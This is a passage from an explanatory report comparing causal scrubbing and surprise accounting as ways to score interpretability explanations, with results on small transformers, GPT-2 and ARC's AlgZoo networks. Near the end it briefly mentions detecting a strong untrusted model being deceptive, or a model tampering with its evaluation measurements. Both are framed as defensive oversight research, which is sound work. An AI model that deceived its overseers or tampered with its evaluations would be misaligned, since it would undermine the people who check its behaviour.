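Another commenter proposed a stronger test that does work. An adversary picks the most damaging replacement from a group of supposedly equivalent inputs and uses it every time, instead of picking replacements at random. If the last number is always +1, half the inputs keep their error of 2 and the other half have an error of 4, for an average of 3. Scheurer's team expected a worst-case score to be a less informative measure of how wrong a hypothesis is, because it changes less smoothly than an average.

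A false hypothesis can also survive an adversary that fails to find the detail the hypothesis leaves out. Redwood's researchers suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. They guessed that the problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

A more basic difficulty is that the two sides may need to redraw the network in incompatible ways. A researcher might split an activation into an estimate and a remainder, while the adversary's objection depends on splitting the same activation into different terms. Each redrawing is legitimate on its own, but it may be impossible to combine them into one graph, which leaves the join undefined. Redwood's researchers considered this serious because they relied heavily on redrawing networks. As of 2022, neither they nor ARC, which had been working on much the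 same problem, had solved it.

### Would counting bits catch cancellation?

Surprise accounting would reveal the false hypotheses in both of Scheurer's examples if the researcher set out to explain every output. The XOR graph outputs the first input bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the second input bit is. If someone predicts the outputs from the second input bit alone, each output therefore has 1 bit of surprise, the same as with no explanation. Someone who was certain that the output equals the second input bit would do even worse, because an event that was assigned probability 0 has infinite surprise. The correct explanation takes 1 bit to specify which of the two input bits the graph copies, and it leaves no surprise.

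Similarly, someone who ignores the last number in the sum example can narrow each output down to two equally likely values, so 1 bit of surprise remains per input. Over 10,000 inputs, the false hypothesis leaves 10,000 bits of surprise, even though it scores 100% on causal scrubbing.

The answer changes if the researcher only wants to explain the average loss. Treating the last number as random gives an estimate of exactly 2, which is correct, so there is no surprise left to count. The researcher can get this estimate without making a false claim about the graph, by leaving out the connection from the last number. Similarly, in the XOR example, leaving out the first bit gives the correct estimate of 0.5. Choosing which true facts to mention can distort surprise accounting in other ways too.

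Explaining only the loss on each input, not the outputs, is enough to reveal the mistake. In the sum example, the false hypothesis predicts an error of 0 a quarter of the time, 2 half the time and 4 a quarter of the time. The actual error is always 2, so the surprise is 1 bit on every input. The XOR hypothesis predicts errors of 0 and 1 with equal probability, so its surprise is also 1 bit per input.

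Noise also interferes less with counting surprise on each input than with comparing outputs. Variation that nobody can explain adds the same number of bits to every explanation's total, so the difference between a true explanation and a false one remains.

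## Where does surprise accounting fail to give a reliable number?

ARC's Boolean circuit gets a score of exactly 23 bits because ARC listed in advance what could have been different about it. A trained network has no such list. Anyone who scores an explanation of one has to choose the alternatives, decide what counts as part of the explanation, and decide what it should explain, and each of these choices can change the score.

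### The alternatives behind each bit

The amount of surprise depends on the reference class, which is the set of possible alternatives and their probabilities. Noticing that the final gate is an OR counts as 1 bit of surprise because ARC took AND and OR as the two equally likely alternatives. If the reference class also included XOR gates and XNOR gates (which output TRUE when their two inputs agree), with all four types equally likely, noticing the OR would count as log₂ 4 = 2 bits for the same circuit.

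ARC has not scored the circuit with four gate types, so the figures here were calculated for this report. The total for the explanation that notices only the final gate rises from 107.25 to 108.25 bits. The full explanation also covers seven pairs of gates, in which the bottom gate always gives the opposite output to the top one. Only one of the four types would do that, so each pair now takes 2 bits instead of 1. The full explanation's total rises from 23 to 31 bits, made up of 2 for the final gate, an unchanged 15 for the NOT gates and 14 for the pairs.

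The bits of optimisation also rise to 31, because ARC's construction now fixes eight gates that could each have been any of four types. The explanation therefore still accounts for everything ARC built into the circuit, as long as both counts use the same reference class.

A different reference class can also reverse a comparison. Under ARC's assumptions, adding the pattern of NOT gates to the explanation lowers the total by 0.08 bits. If NOT gates normally appeared on a quarter of wires instead of half, a pair of wires would differ with probability 0.375 and match with probability 0.625, so describing the pattern would take about 16.1 bits instead of 15. If the rest of ARC's calculation stayed the same, the total would be about 108.2 bits, which is higher than the total for an explanation that stops at the final gate. The full explanation would still have a much lower total, at about 24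 bits.

The choice matters more for a neural network, whose weights could have taken a huge range of values. Quoting a weight to one more decimal place takes about 3.3 extra bits. Doing this for every parameter in an 8,500-parameter transformer, like the one Wu studied, would add about 28,000 bits to the explanation.

Hilton considers the arbitrary choice of reference class an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise. ARC wants to allow explanations that use other reference classes, combine several, or use "subjective" ones without exact probabilities. In 2024, Hilton said ARC was preparing a paper on these topics but the core issue remained unresolved.

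How to encode the structure in a network still seems to be unresolved. ARC acknowledges in its 2026 overview that it has no good way to do it. Its best guess is to use sophistication, a relative of Kolmogorov complexity. A random string has high Kolmogorov complexity, even though "it's random" is all there is to say about it. Sophistication avoids this by counting only the program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member, and not the bits that pick the string out of that set.

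For a network, this would mean describing a distribution from which its weights look like a typical draw. The reference class would then be part of the explanation, so its description would add to the total surprise. But ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example. The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. Switching computers changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a network with a trillion parameters but could be much larger than a 23-bit explanation.

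### Three ways to count the surprise of an explanation

Even with an agreed reference class, "the surprise of the explanation" can mean at least three things: its description length, its information gain, or the number of computational steps needed to turn it into an estimate. Information gain is how far the explanation raises the probability of what is actually there. If it raises that probability from q to p, the gain is log₂(p/q).

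Description length and information gain agree on the Boolean circuit. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one yes-or-no answer and raises the probability of an OR from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1 bit. Noticing the pattern of gates raises the probability of an AND in the top half paired with an OR in the bottom half from 1/4 to 1/2, which is again a gain of 1 bit per pair.

The two measures give different numbers when a fact is a matter of degree. One of ARC's methods, covariance propagation, treats the activations in each layer as normally distributed and works out how they vary together. An explanation for this method could be a list of the pairs of activations to treat as correlated, with every other pair presumed independent. A layer of 1,000 activations has 499,500 pairs, so naming one takes about 19 bits, however strong the correlation is. But the information gain grows with the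 strength of the correlation. By the standard formula for two normal variables, it is about 0.007 bits for a correlation of 0.1, 1.2 bits for 0.9 and 2.8 bits for 0.99.

A researcher who used information gain could therefore list thousands of weak correlations and add almost no bits to the total, while one who used description length would add 19 bits for each.

Overlapping facts cause a similar disagreement. Suppose three wires in a circuit always carry the same value. Counting 1 bit for each of the three matching pairs gives a total of 3 bits. But any two of these matches imply the third. The explanation reduces eight equally likely combinations to two, so the information gain is only 2 bits.

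### Information hidden in the estimator

Description length and information gain both leave out the estimator, the algorithm that turns an explanation into an estimate. This makes it possible to cheat. Suppose the estimator for the Boolean circuit has a single switch. When the switch is off, the estimator treats each output as a coin toss. When the switch is on, the estimator runs the circuit on all 256 inputs and reports the results. The explanation is then just the word "on", which takes 1 bit to state and leaves no surprise. The total is 1 bit, far below 23, even though nobody has learned why the circuit always outputs TRUE.

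ARC's own calculation has a milder version of this problem. After counting 15 bits for the pattern of NOT gates, ARC works through the circuit layer by layer to find how strongly the two halves are correlated. This step requires arithmetic and a description of how the gates are connected, but the score includes no bits for either.

Counting computation in the score would reveal the switch. Running the circuit on all 256 possible inputs takes 3,840 gate evaluations, 15 for each input. Checking the 23-bit explanation takes 23 steps: 15 comparisons between wires, seven between gates, and one check of the final gate. Each additional input wire doubles the number of cases to run, so the difference grows quickly. Counting computation would also help researchers compare estimators that need different kinds of explanation. However, as with proofs, nobody knows how many operations should count as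 one bit.

ARC met the same kind of cheating when it set a new goal in 2025. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the goal as estimating a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. In the first version of this goal, the explanation could be about as long as the list of the network's parameters, so it had enough room to include the average output for the estimator to copy.

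ARC's remedy was to choose the question at random. ARC divides the network's input into two parts. One part, called the context, takes a random value, and the estimator has to predict the network's average output for that context. If there are enough contexts, an explanation of limited length can't list the answer for each one, so it has to contain something more general about the network.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC uses without a formal definition. Roughly, the estimator may not assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a simple argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to connect those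 100 inputs with the rest. An estimator that checks every input assumes nothing about unchecked ones, so this rule doesn't exclude the switch, and only the time limit can.

An explanation either meets these conditions or doesn't, so the new goal doesn't produce a total in bits. ARC still expects a trade-off between an explanation's length and its computing time. Its example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed could reproduce the network's weights, but running it would mean repeating the training. ARC suggests that a good explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

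### True facts that mislead

Adding a true statement to a heuristic explanation can make its estimate worse, though adding one to a proof can't make the conclusion false. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. An unknown digit averages 4.5, so the first estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The true sum is 78. Learning that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 90.5, which is further from the truth. The estimate is only guaranteed to be right once all the digits are known.

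Someone who chooses which digits to reveal can distort the estimate much more, even if every digit revealed is correct. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. Revealing only those gives an estimate of 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. The other eleven add up to 18, and revealing only those gives 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5.

Surprise accounting gives some protection against this. Each revealed digit adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the nine high digits add about 30. Revealing them also raises the surprise of the true sum, 78, from about 5.6 bits to about 13. The total therefore rises from 5.6 to about 43 bits, and the score correctly rejects the selection.

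But this calculation requires the true sum, so someone who is estimating the sum because they don't know it can't use it. The paper likewise concludes that surprise accounting would not prevent a selective argument from skewing an estimate. It would mainly help in the search for good arguments, by favouring short explanations over long calculations. (Revealing all twenty digits takes about 66 bits, so here giving no explanation scores best.) The paper leaves open whether the estimator should be able to detect that an argument is selective.

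The same thing can happen when the facts concern parts of a network. Suppose a network's loss would be 10 without components A, B and N. A lowers the loss by 8, B lowers it by 5, and N raises it by 5, so the actual loss is 2.

| Components in the explanation | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A | 2 |
| A and N | 7 |
| A, N and B | 2 |

An explanation that includes only A gives the right answer. Adding N and B takes more bits and doesn't improve the estimate, so a search for the lowest total would stop at A. Inhibitory heads cause a similar problem for causal scrubbing.

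The omission matters if someone later uses the explanation to look for inputs on which the network does well for an unusual reason, which ARC calls mechanistic anomalies. Suppose that on one input B is inactive, but another component, C, lowers the loss by 5 in its place. The explanation that mentions only A correctly predicts a loss of 2, so nothing seems unusual. Someone who knew about A, N and B would expect a loss of 7 with B inactive, and could tell from the actual loss of 2 that something else had lowered it.

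One possible remedy for cherry-picked arguments is a debate in which one side adds facts that raise the estimate and the other adds facts that lower it. Redwood's adversarial joins rest on a similar idea. In the digit example, a debate would end with all twenty digits revealed and the correct sum. ARC discusses cherry-picked arguments in its 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. It has found that such debates don't settle on an answer in general.

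### Combining facts into one estimate

Even when nobody is trying to mislead, an estimator needs a rule for combining the facts it is given, and different rules leave different amounts of surprise. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* looks for such a rule based on the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its current estimate is 90 before it is given the digit for √101, its next estimate should also be 90 on average. If that average were 92, the current estimate should already be 92.

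Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The requirement is then:

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

The left side is the estimator's prediction, given only Π′, of what it would estimate given all of Π. The right side is its current estimate. Probability theory has a corresponding rule for averages, the law of iterated expectations. The paper adds a stronger requirement, that the estimator's errors should also be uncorrelated with its estimates of other quantities. If they were correlated, the estimator could have used those estimates to correct the errors.

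An estimator might be able to satisfy the equation without being any better at combining facts, by using a special rule that repeats its current estimate whenever it has to predict its own later one. The paper therefore considers a more objective requirement, that the errors average out to zero over many similar problems, but rejects it.

One of the paper's test cases is the permanent of a grid of numbers. To calculate it, you choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible choice. For a grid with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), the permanent is 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 0. The calculation is very slow for large grids, so the paper considers three ways to estimate it, each presuming independence differently. For the grid above, the estimate based on row totals is 0, while those based on column totals and on the total of the whole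 grid are both 0.5, so presuming independence doesn't determine a unique starting estimate.

The three estimates can be combined in a weighted sum whose errors average out to zero, but the sum is sometimes an impossible answer. For a three-by-three grid with a single 1 and eight 0s, it is negative, although a grid without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the whole-grid estimate. It never gives a negative number for such grids, but its errors don't average out to zero. In the paper's other test case, there is probably no efficient way to find the right weights.

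The paper describes another limitation as perhaps the greatest: the choice of "similar problems" seems arbitrary. Someone has to decide what else the problem could have been, much as in the reference-class problem. Christiano and his coauthors wanted an approach that didn't need this choice, but had none to propose that satisfied them.

### What the explanation has to explain

The surprise that remains after an explanation also depends on several choices, including how many inputs to count. ARC added up the surprise over all 256 inputs to the Boolean circuit. A researcher studying a language model would have to use a sample, and the best explanation can depend on the sample's size. The table shows another original calculation, the circuit's totals when only some of its inputs are counted.

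| Inputs counted | No explanation | Final OR gate | Final OR gate and NOT gates | All gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 9.3 | 23.1 | 23 |
| 100 | 100 | 42.5 | 51.6 | 23 |
| 256 | 256 | 107.25 | 107.17 | 23 |

With 20 inputs, the complete explanation scores worse than no explanation. Stating the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and reduces surprise by only about 0.06 bits per input, so 255 inputs are needed to offset those 15 bits. With unlimited inputs, any fact that reduced the surprise of each input by a fixed amount would be worth including, however many bits it took to state.

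Explaining a single number, such as the average accuracy, avoids adding up inputs, but surprise requires a probability and many estimators produce only a best guess. Wu's estimate for the trained transformer, for example, was 0.00002 too high. If the estimate rules out every other value, the surprise is infinite. If it comes with a normally distributed error, the surprise depends on the standard deviation of that error. For values rounded to five decimal places, a standard deviation of 0.0001 gives about 4.7 bits, and one of 0.01 gives about 11.3.

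Surprise accounting also gives no fixed total when outputs are continuous, because the total depends on the precision used. Recording the accuracy to six decimal places instead of five would add about 3.3 bits to both figures. The difference between two explanations stays the same, so researchers can still compare them, but the total is hard to compare with the number of bits of optimisation that went into the network.

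Researchers also have to decide which behaviour to explain. Hilton has suggested finding the best explanation of a model's overall loss, then adjusting it to focus on a rare event that matters for safety. Hilton added that, for rare events, ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting.

By 2026, ARC had dropped its plan to find a separate explanation for each behaviour. It hoped instead for one explanation, about as large as the network, that would help to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need extra advice, roughly as long as the question. *Returning to ARC* also makes the quality of an answer depend on computing time. It conjectures that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with more computation than estimates from the best empirical method.

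Under this plan, the estimator can compute unstructured details itself. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten affect the output. By chance, the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible values of those ten bits. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter, but not the 49%, because there is no reason for that figure. The estimator finds it by checking all 1,024 cases, which adds to the computing time instead of the bit count.

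## What have the two methods shown on trained networks?

Researchers have tried both methods mainly on very small networks, and few explanations have scored well. Causal scrubbing showed that some widely accepted circuits leave out much of what the network does. ARC has used surprise accounting to explain a network with 10 parameters, but not one with 432. Redwood and ARC have since put more weight on other ways of judging explanations.

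### The bracket checker

Redwood's bracket checker is a transformer with three layers of two attention heads each. It classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced and gets 99.99% of random sequences right.

The broadest hypothesis, that only the two counting heads and the depth head pass important information directly to the output, recovered 93% of the loss. Redwood Research then added claims about where these heads get their information:

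| Claims about the bracket checker | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads inform the output | 93% |
| Also, the counting heads rely on a first-layer head that measures the proportion of opening brackets | 88% |
| Instead, the depth head relies on a separate check at each position | 84% |
| All of these claims | 72% |

Redwood's researchers concluded that the explanation was reasonable but subtly wrong in several ways. It either missed some pathways or misidentified some of the features that the network uses.

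These percentages make the explanation look better than it is. When the researchers replaced the output of the first-layer head with its output on a random sequence, they still recovered 84% of the loss. The claim about what that head measures therefore accounts for only about four points of the 88%.

A classifier that ignored the brackets would also have scored well. About 26% of the sequences are balanced, so a classifier that always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57, which is a score of 87% on Redwood's scale. The hypothesis with all the claims had a loss of 1.22, more than twice as high.

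This is partly because the network is almost always very confident, so the loss is large whenever a swap changes its answer. The scrubbed network does better when measured by accuracy. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

### Induction heads

Redwood's second test used a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no other components. The researchers chose texts ending in words after which induction often helps, and identified two induction heads in the second layer.

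*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* defines 0% as the loss when both induction heads receive a random text, rather than the loss with shuffled labels. That loss was 0.213 and the intact model's was 0.160, so each percentage is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis explains. This scale is more demanding because a hypothesis gets no credit for what the rest of the model does.

The researchers began with the simple account of induction, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head. They tested its claims about the query, the key and the value separately and then together:

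| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include the average effect of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replace three of those heads with a simple rule, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

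The first revision accounts for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token. These heads change the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads may have learned to use the changed version. The researchers kept the first-layer heads' average effect but scrubbed how their attention varies from text to text.

For the next revision, they considered that the model might match several tokens at once. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, a later "Mr D" is better evidence than "D" alone that the name is about to recur.

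The score was still only 76%, and the researchers traced part of the remaining loss to three first-layer heads. In any particular text, these heads attend to the current token and all its earlier copies, but averaged over many texts, they attend mostly to the current token and only slightly to other tokens. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head intact raised the score to 91%.

That hypothesis barely describes what the four heads do, so the researchers looked for a more specific one. A first-layer head takes only the tokens themselves as input, so attending to another copy of "Democratic" has the same result as attending to the current one. They therefore replaced the three heads with idealised versions that attend only to the current token. They used these versions only for the queries and returned to the earlier, more restrictive treatment of the keys. The score fell to 86%, but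 the new hypothesis was a definite claim about how the model works.

When the researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the original paper on induction heads, they roughly predicted the simple account's low score. Still, 35% is a poor result for the standard example of a circuit. The basic mechanism exists, but these heads also rely on many other pathways.

### Completing names in GPT-2

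Redwood later applied causal scrubbing to the name-completion circuit in GPT-2, a much larger model than the other two. The circuit is meant to explain why the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. In an earlier test, replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations preserved 87% of this preference.

Causal scrubbing preserved 50%, even though the researcher let information pass freely through every non-attention layer. The figure was only 22% for a more specific hypothesis about where the attention heads get their information. Results varied greatly between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points, so each average over 100 sentences is uncertain by about six points.

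The scrubbing test was harder because resampling is more disruptive than averaging here, and because it kept only the connections between heads that the hypothesis mentions, while the earlier test kept whole heads. The researcher, who had helped to find the circuit, concluded that it was a worse explanation than one would expect from the 87% figure, but did not abandon it. The circuit may still be one of the best small sets of pathways for explaining the behaviour, with many others making up the rest.

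### Training networks to have simpler circuits

The low scores could mean that researchers haven't found the right explanations, or that ordinary networks don't have simple ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) approached the problem by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

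They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a network has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below 0.15. The search switches nodes on or off, balancing a low task loss against a small number of nodes left on. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation from the training data.

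Circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary networks with the same overall loss on Python code. Removing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the circuit's task.

Gao and colleagues spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the network must produce the matching mark.

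Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head uses a high average to identify a nested list. The average falls as more tokens follow the opening brackets, so the network may close a long nested list as if it were flat. For example, if two of the first 10 tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.2, but it drops to 0.05 if the list grows to 40 tokens without any more brackets.

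The researchers confirmed that the network makes this mistake on long lists, even with all its nodes switched on. Ordinary networks of similar ability make it too. The researchers could also make the sparse network close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, which would require any two activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. They tested something similar by allowing each node only two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. Some nodes need more than two values, such as one that distinguishes being outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

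Causal scrubbing would also replace irrelevant nodes with activations from random inputs. In early experiments, the team found this test much harder to pass than one that replaces them with averages. They argue that using averages does little to weaken the test, because unusual values should damage a network more often than they help it. But averages also remove any interference the omitted nodes normally cause, so a small circuit might work only because that interference is gone. Showing that the circuit is necessary doesn't rule this out. The paper concludes that full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

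Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way. As a partial alternative, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

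### AlgZoo

ARC also studies unusually simple networks. AlgZoo, which it released in January 2026, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each. A neuron outputs zero whenever its result would otherwise be negative.

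The smallest network ARC analysed in this family has two hidden neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts.

ARC built an ideal version by hand that is easy to follow. After the network reads both numbers, one neuron holds x₁ − x₀ and the other holds x₀ − x₁, with any negative value replaced by zero. If the numbers are 5 and 3, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and the network correctly chooses the second position.

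The trained network only approximates this. Different combinations of its neurons switch on for different inputs, dividing the possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the network's margin in favor of the second position is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the region. In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is right. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two regions, so a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal there. They match to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, and the small mismatch accounts for the network's errors.

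ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of four parameters is greater than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions | 4 bits |
| That a₀ and a₁ nearly match in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 bits |
| **Total** | **40 bits** |

Almost no surprise remains after the explanation, because the estimated error rate is very close to the measured one. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding, since training probably had to make the numbers match this closely. But nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation training supplied, so ARC's claim that 40 bits is about right is a judgement. The only firm limit on that number is 320 bits, if each parameter is stored as a 32-bit number.

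The next network has 32 parameters and four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would no longer be good enough, so ARC used approximate symmetries to cover several regions at once. The researchers think they "more-or-less" understand this network, but are less sure than with the smaller one. They used what they learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

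The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number before the most recent one, and a second holds how much the most recent number raised that maximum. The other three each hold the difference between the most recent number and a maximum, which for two of them leaves out one earlier number.

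For this task, it is useful to compute the maximum of the list with one number left out. With the list 9, 4, 7, leaving out 9 gives a maximum of 7, the second-largest number, and leaving out 4 or 7 gives 9. ARC used this idea to build a network that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 hidden neurons, so the trained network can't work in quite the same way. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections that are harder to interpret.

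ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it doesn't yet give an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, though many interpretability researchers might report these five neurons as a partial success. The descriptions of the neurons are approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complex neurons.

### From bits to squared error

ARC now concentrates less on surprise and more on how accurate an estimate is for the amount of computing it takes. It compares each method with random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting how often it is right. If the true accuracy is p, the mean squared error of an estimate from n samples is

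p(1 − p) / n

For the network with 432 parameters, p is 0.953. With 1,000 samples, the mean squared error is about 0.000045, or a typical error of 0.67 percentage points. With 100,000 samples, the typical error falls to about 0.07 points. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate must be at least this accurate with the same amount of computing.

ARC easily beat sampling on the smallest network. It found the accuracy to within one part in 13,000 with a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of samples to get as close. On the network with 32 parameters, ARC roughly matched sampling.

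ARC had not matched sampling on the 432-parameter network, and has invited other researchers to try. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC proposes adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions of the network. Using networks trained from different random starting points would be a better test but would take more computation. ARC would regard success on most of the larger networks in AlgZoo as a major research breakthrough.

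Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues beat sampling on networks with random weights, but those networks were much wider than the ones in AlgZoo and had no learned structure to explain.

Squared error has practical advantages over surprise. Researchers don't have to choose a reference class or decide how many bits each check should count for. ARC also thinks it is generally easier to match sampling than to reach a full understanding. But we can't tell from a low squared error whether an explanation is complete, whereas surprise accounting sets a standard for completeness, at least in principle.

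### What the methods cost to run

A Redwood Research team member confirmed in a reply to a commenter that causal scrubbing's exponential running time is a problem, and mentioned several efforts to fix it.

The amount of computation causal scrubbing needs depends on what the hypothesis specifies. Testing the most detailed hypothesis about the bracket checker meant combining up to 51 inputs in a single run. The induction hypotheses needed only two, the original text and one random text, because they mostly specified which connections matter and left out what each node computes.

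Automated Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), a method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, searches for simple hypotheses of this kind. It starts with the whole network and removes connections that make little difference to a chosen measure of performance. The researcher doesn't have to propose a circuit first, but someone still has to work out what the parts of the resulting circuit do.

In a comment on Redwood Research's post, one of ACDC's developers said ACDC was also somewhat inefficient, because there are many edges to test. Later methods adjust all the edges together instead of testing them one by one.

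The search that Gao and colleagues used also adjusts all its switches together, but it has many settings that are hard to choose. The team ran the search 256 times for each combination of network and task to find good settings. The search produced a small circuit but no interpretation of it.

Explaining a network region by region also takes much more work as the network grows. The AlgZoo network with 10 parameters has two neurons that update twice, so there are only four points at which a neuron can be on or off. The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons that update ten times, so there are 160 such points. Most combinations of on and off may never occur, but ARC expects the number of regions to grow exponentially with depth.

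At 32 bits per parameter, the larger network's weights take up 13,824 bits. If checking each region added one bit of surprise, an explanation that covered more than 13,824 regions would contain more surprise than the weights could account for. It would also be too slow to compete with sampling, which runs the network only once per sample.

### What the numbers are good for

Shlegeris said he didn't know what the percentages meant. He would have been inclined to accept the explanations as basically correct if they had scored around 95%. They scored much lower, and he couldn't tell whether they were good enough to help make AI systems safe or too incomplete to be useful.

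Even a high score can be misleading. Suppose a large language model has a loss of 2 on some task, random guessing has a loss of 10, and scrubbing raises the model's loss to 2.5. The explanation recovers almost 94% of the loss. But a much smaller model might also have a loss of 2.5, so the explanation may completely miss an ability that only the large model has.

Shlegeris was more pessimistic in a later retrospective, posted as a comment on Redwood Research's article. He still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, "by a pretty large margin", and doubted that anything simpler could give a single score for a whole explanation. But he thought its main contribution was negative. The results had helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability, and he wished Redwood had never started.

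He doubted that anyone had produced, or could produce, a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. If he is right, there is little point in measuring faithfulness precisely. He recommended that people who work with the insides of models judge their techniques by performance on downstream tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it, or training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

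Shlegeris also said that few researchers had adopted causal scrubbing because it is inconvenient to implement and makes explanations look bad, so they had little incentive to use it. An early commenter had suggested another reason, that the method might set too high a standard for what counts as a real circuit.

Another commenter agreed with much of the retrospective but thought it understated how often people had used the method. This commenter had tested published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic and found that the explanations held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to check their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. These examples support the method as a test, but they all involve small networks, so they don't resolve the doubt about larger ones.

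Thomas Kwa asked whether Shlegeris was equally pessimistic about unlabelled circuits, such as those ACDC finds, if they performed well on a downstream task. Another participant replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations that people can fully understand, and had no strong opinion about unlabelled circuits.

Work on the bracket-counting circuit in the sparse network provides a good example of the kind of test Shlegeris wanted. Gao and colleagues used their explanation of the circuit to predict a failure on long lists, and the whole network failed as predicted. The explanation was useful even though it did not meet causal scrubbing's standards. One correct prediction doesn't establish that the circuit is complete, but it is easier to interpret than a score of 86%.

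ARC also wants to use explanations for practical purposes, such as estimating the probability of rare events. Sampling is a poor way to do this because if a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, 10,000 samples will usually contain no examples of it.

However, matching sampling's squared error may not be enough here. With 10,000 samples, the mean squared error for this event is about 10⁻¹⁰. Always guessing that the probability is zero gives a squared error of only 10⁻¹², even though that guess provides no information. Sampling has a lower error than this guess only after more than a million runs. The principle ARC is trying to establish covers any computing budget, including budgets that large, but matching sampling on a small budget would reveal little about rare events.

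ARC's other main use for explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection, noticing when a model behaves normally for an unusual reason. Redwood Research described a related idea in 2022. Suppose a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one usually choose the same actions. An algorithm might compare the explanations of their choices and find signs that the stronger model is being deceptive. Neither use would require anyone to understand the explanations, as long as a computer could find and check them.

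## Can the two scores be combined into one?

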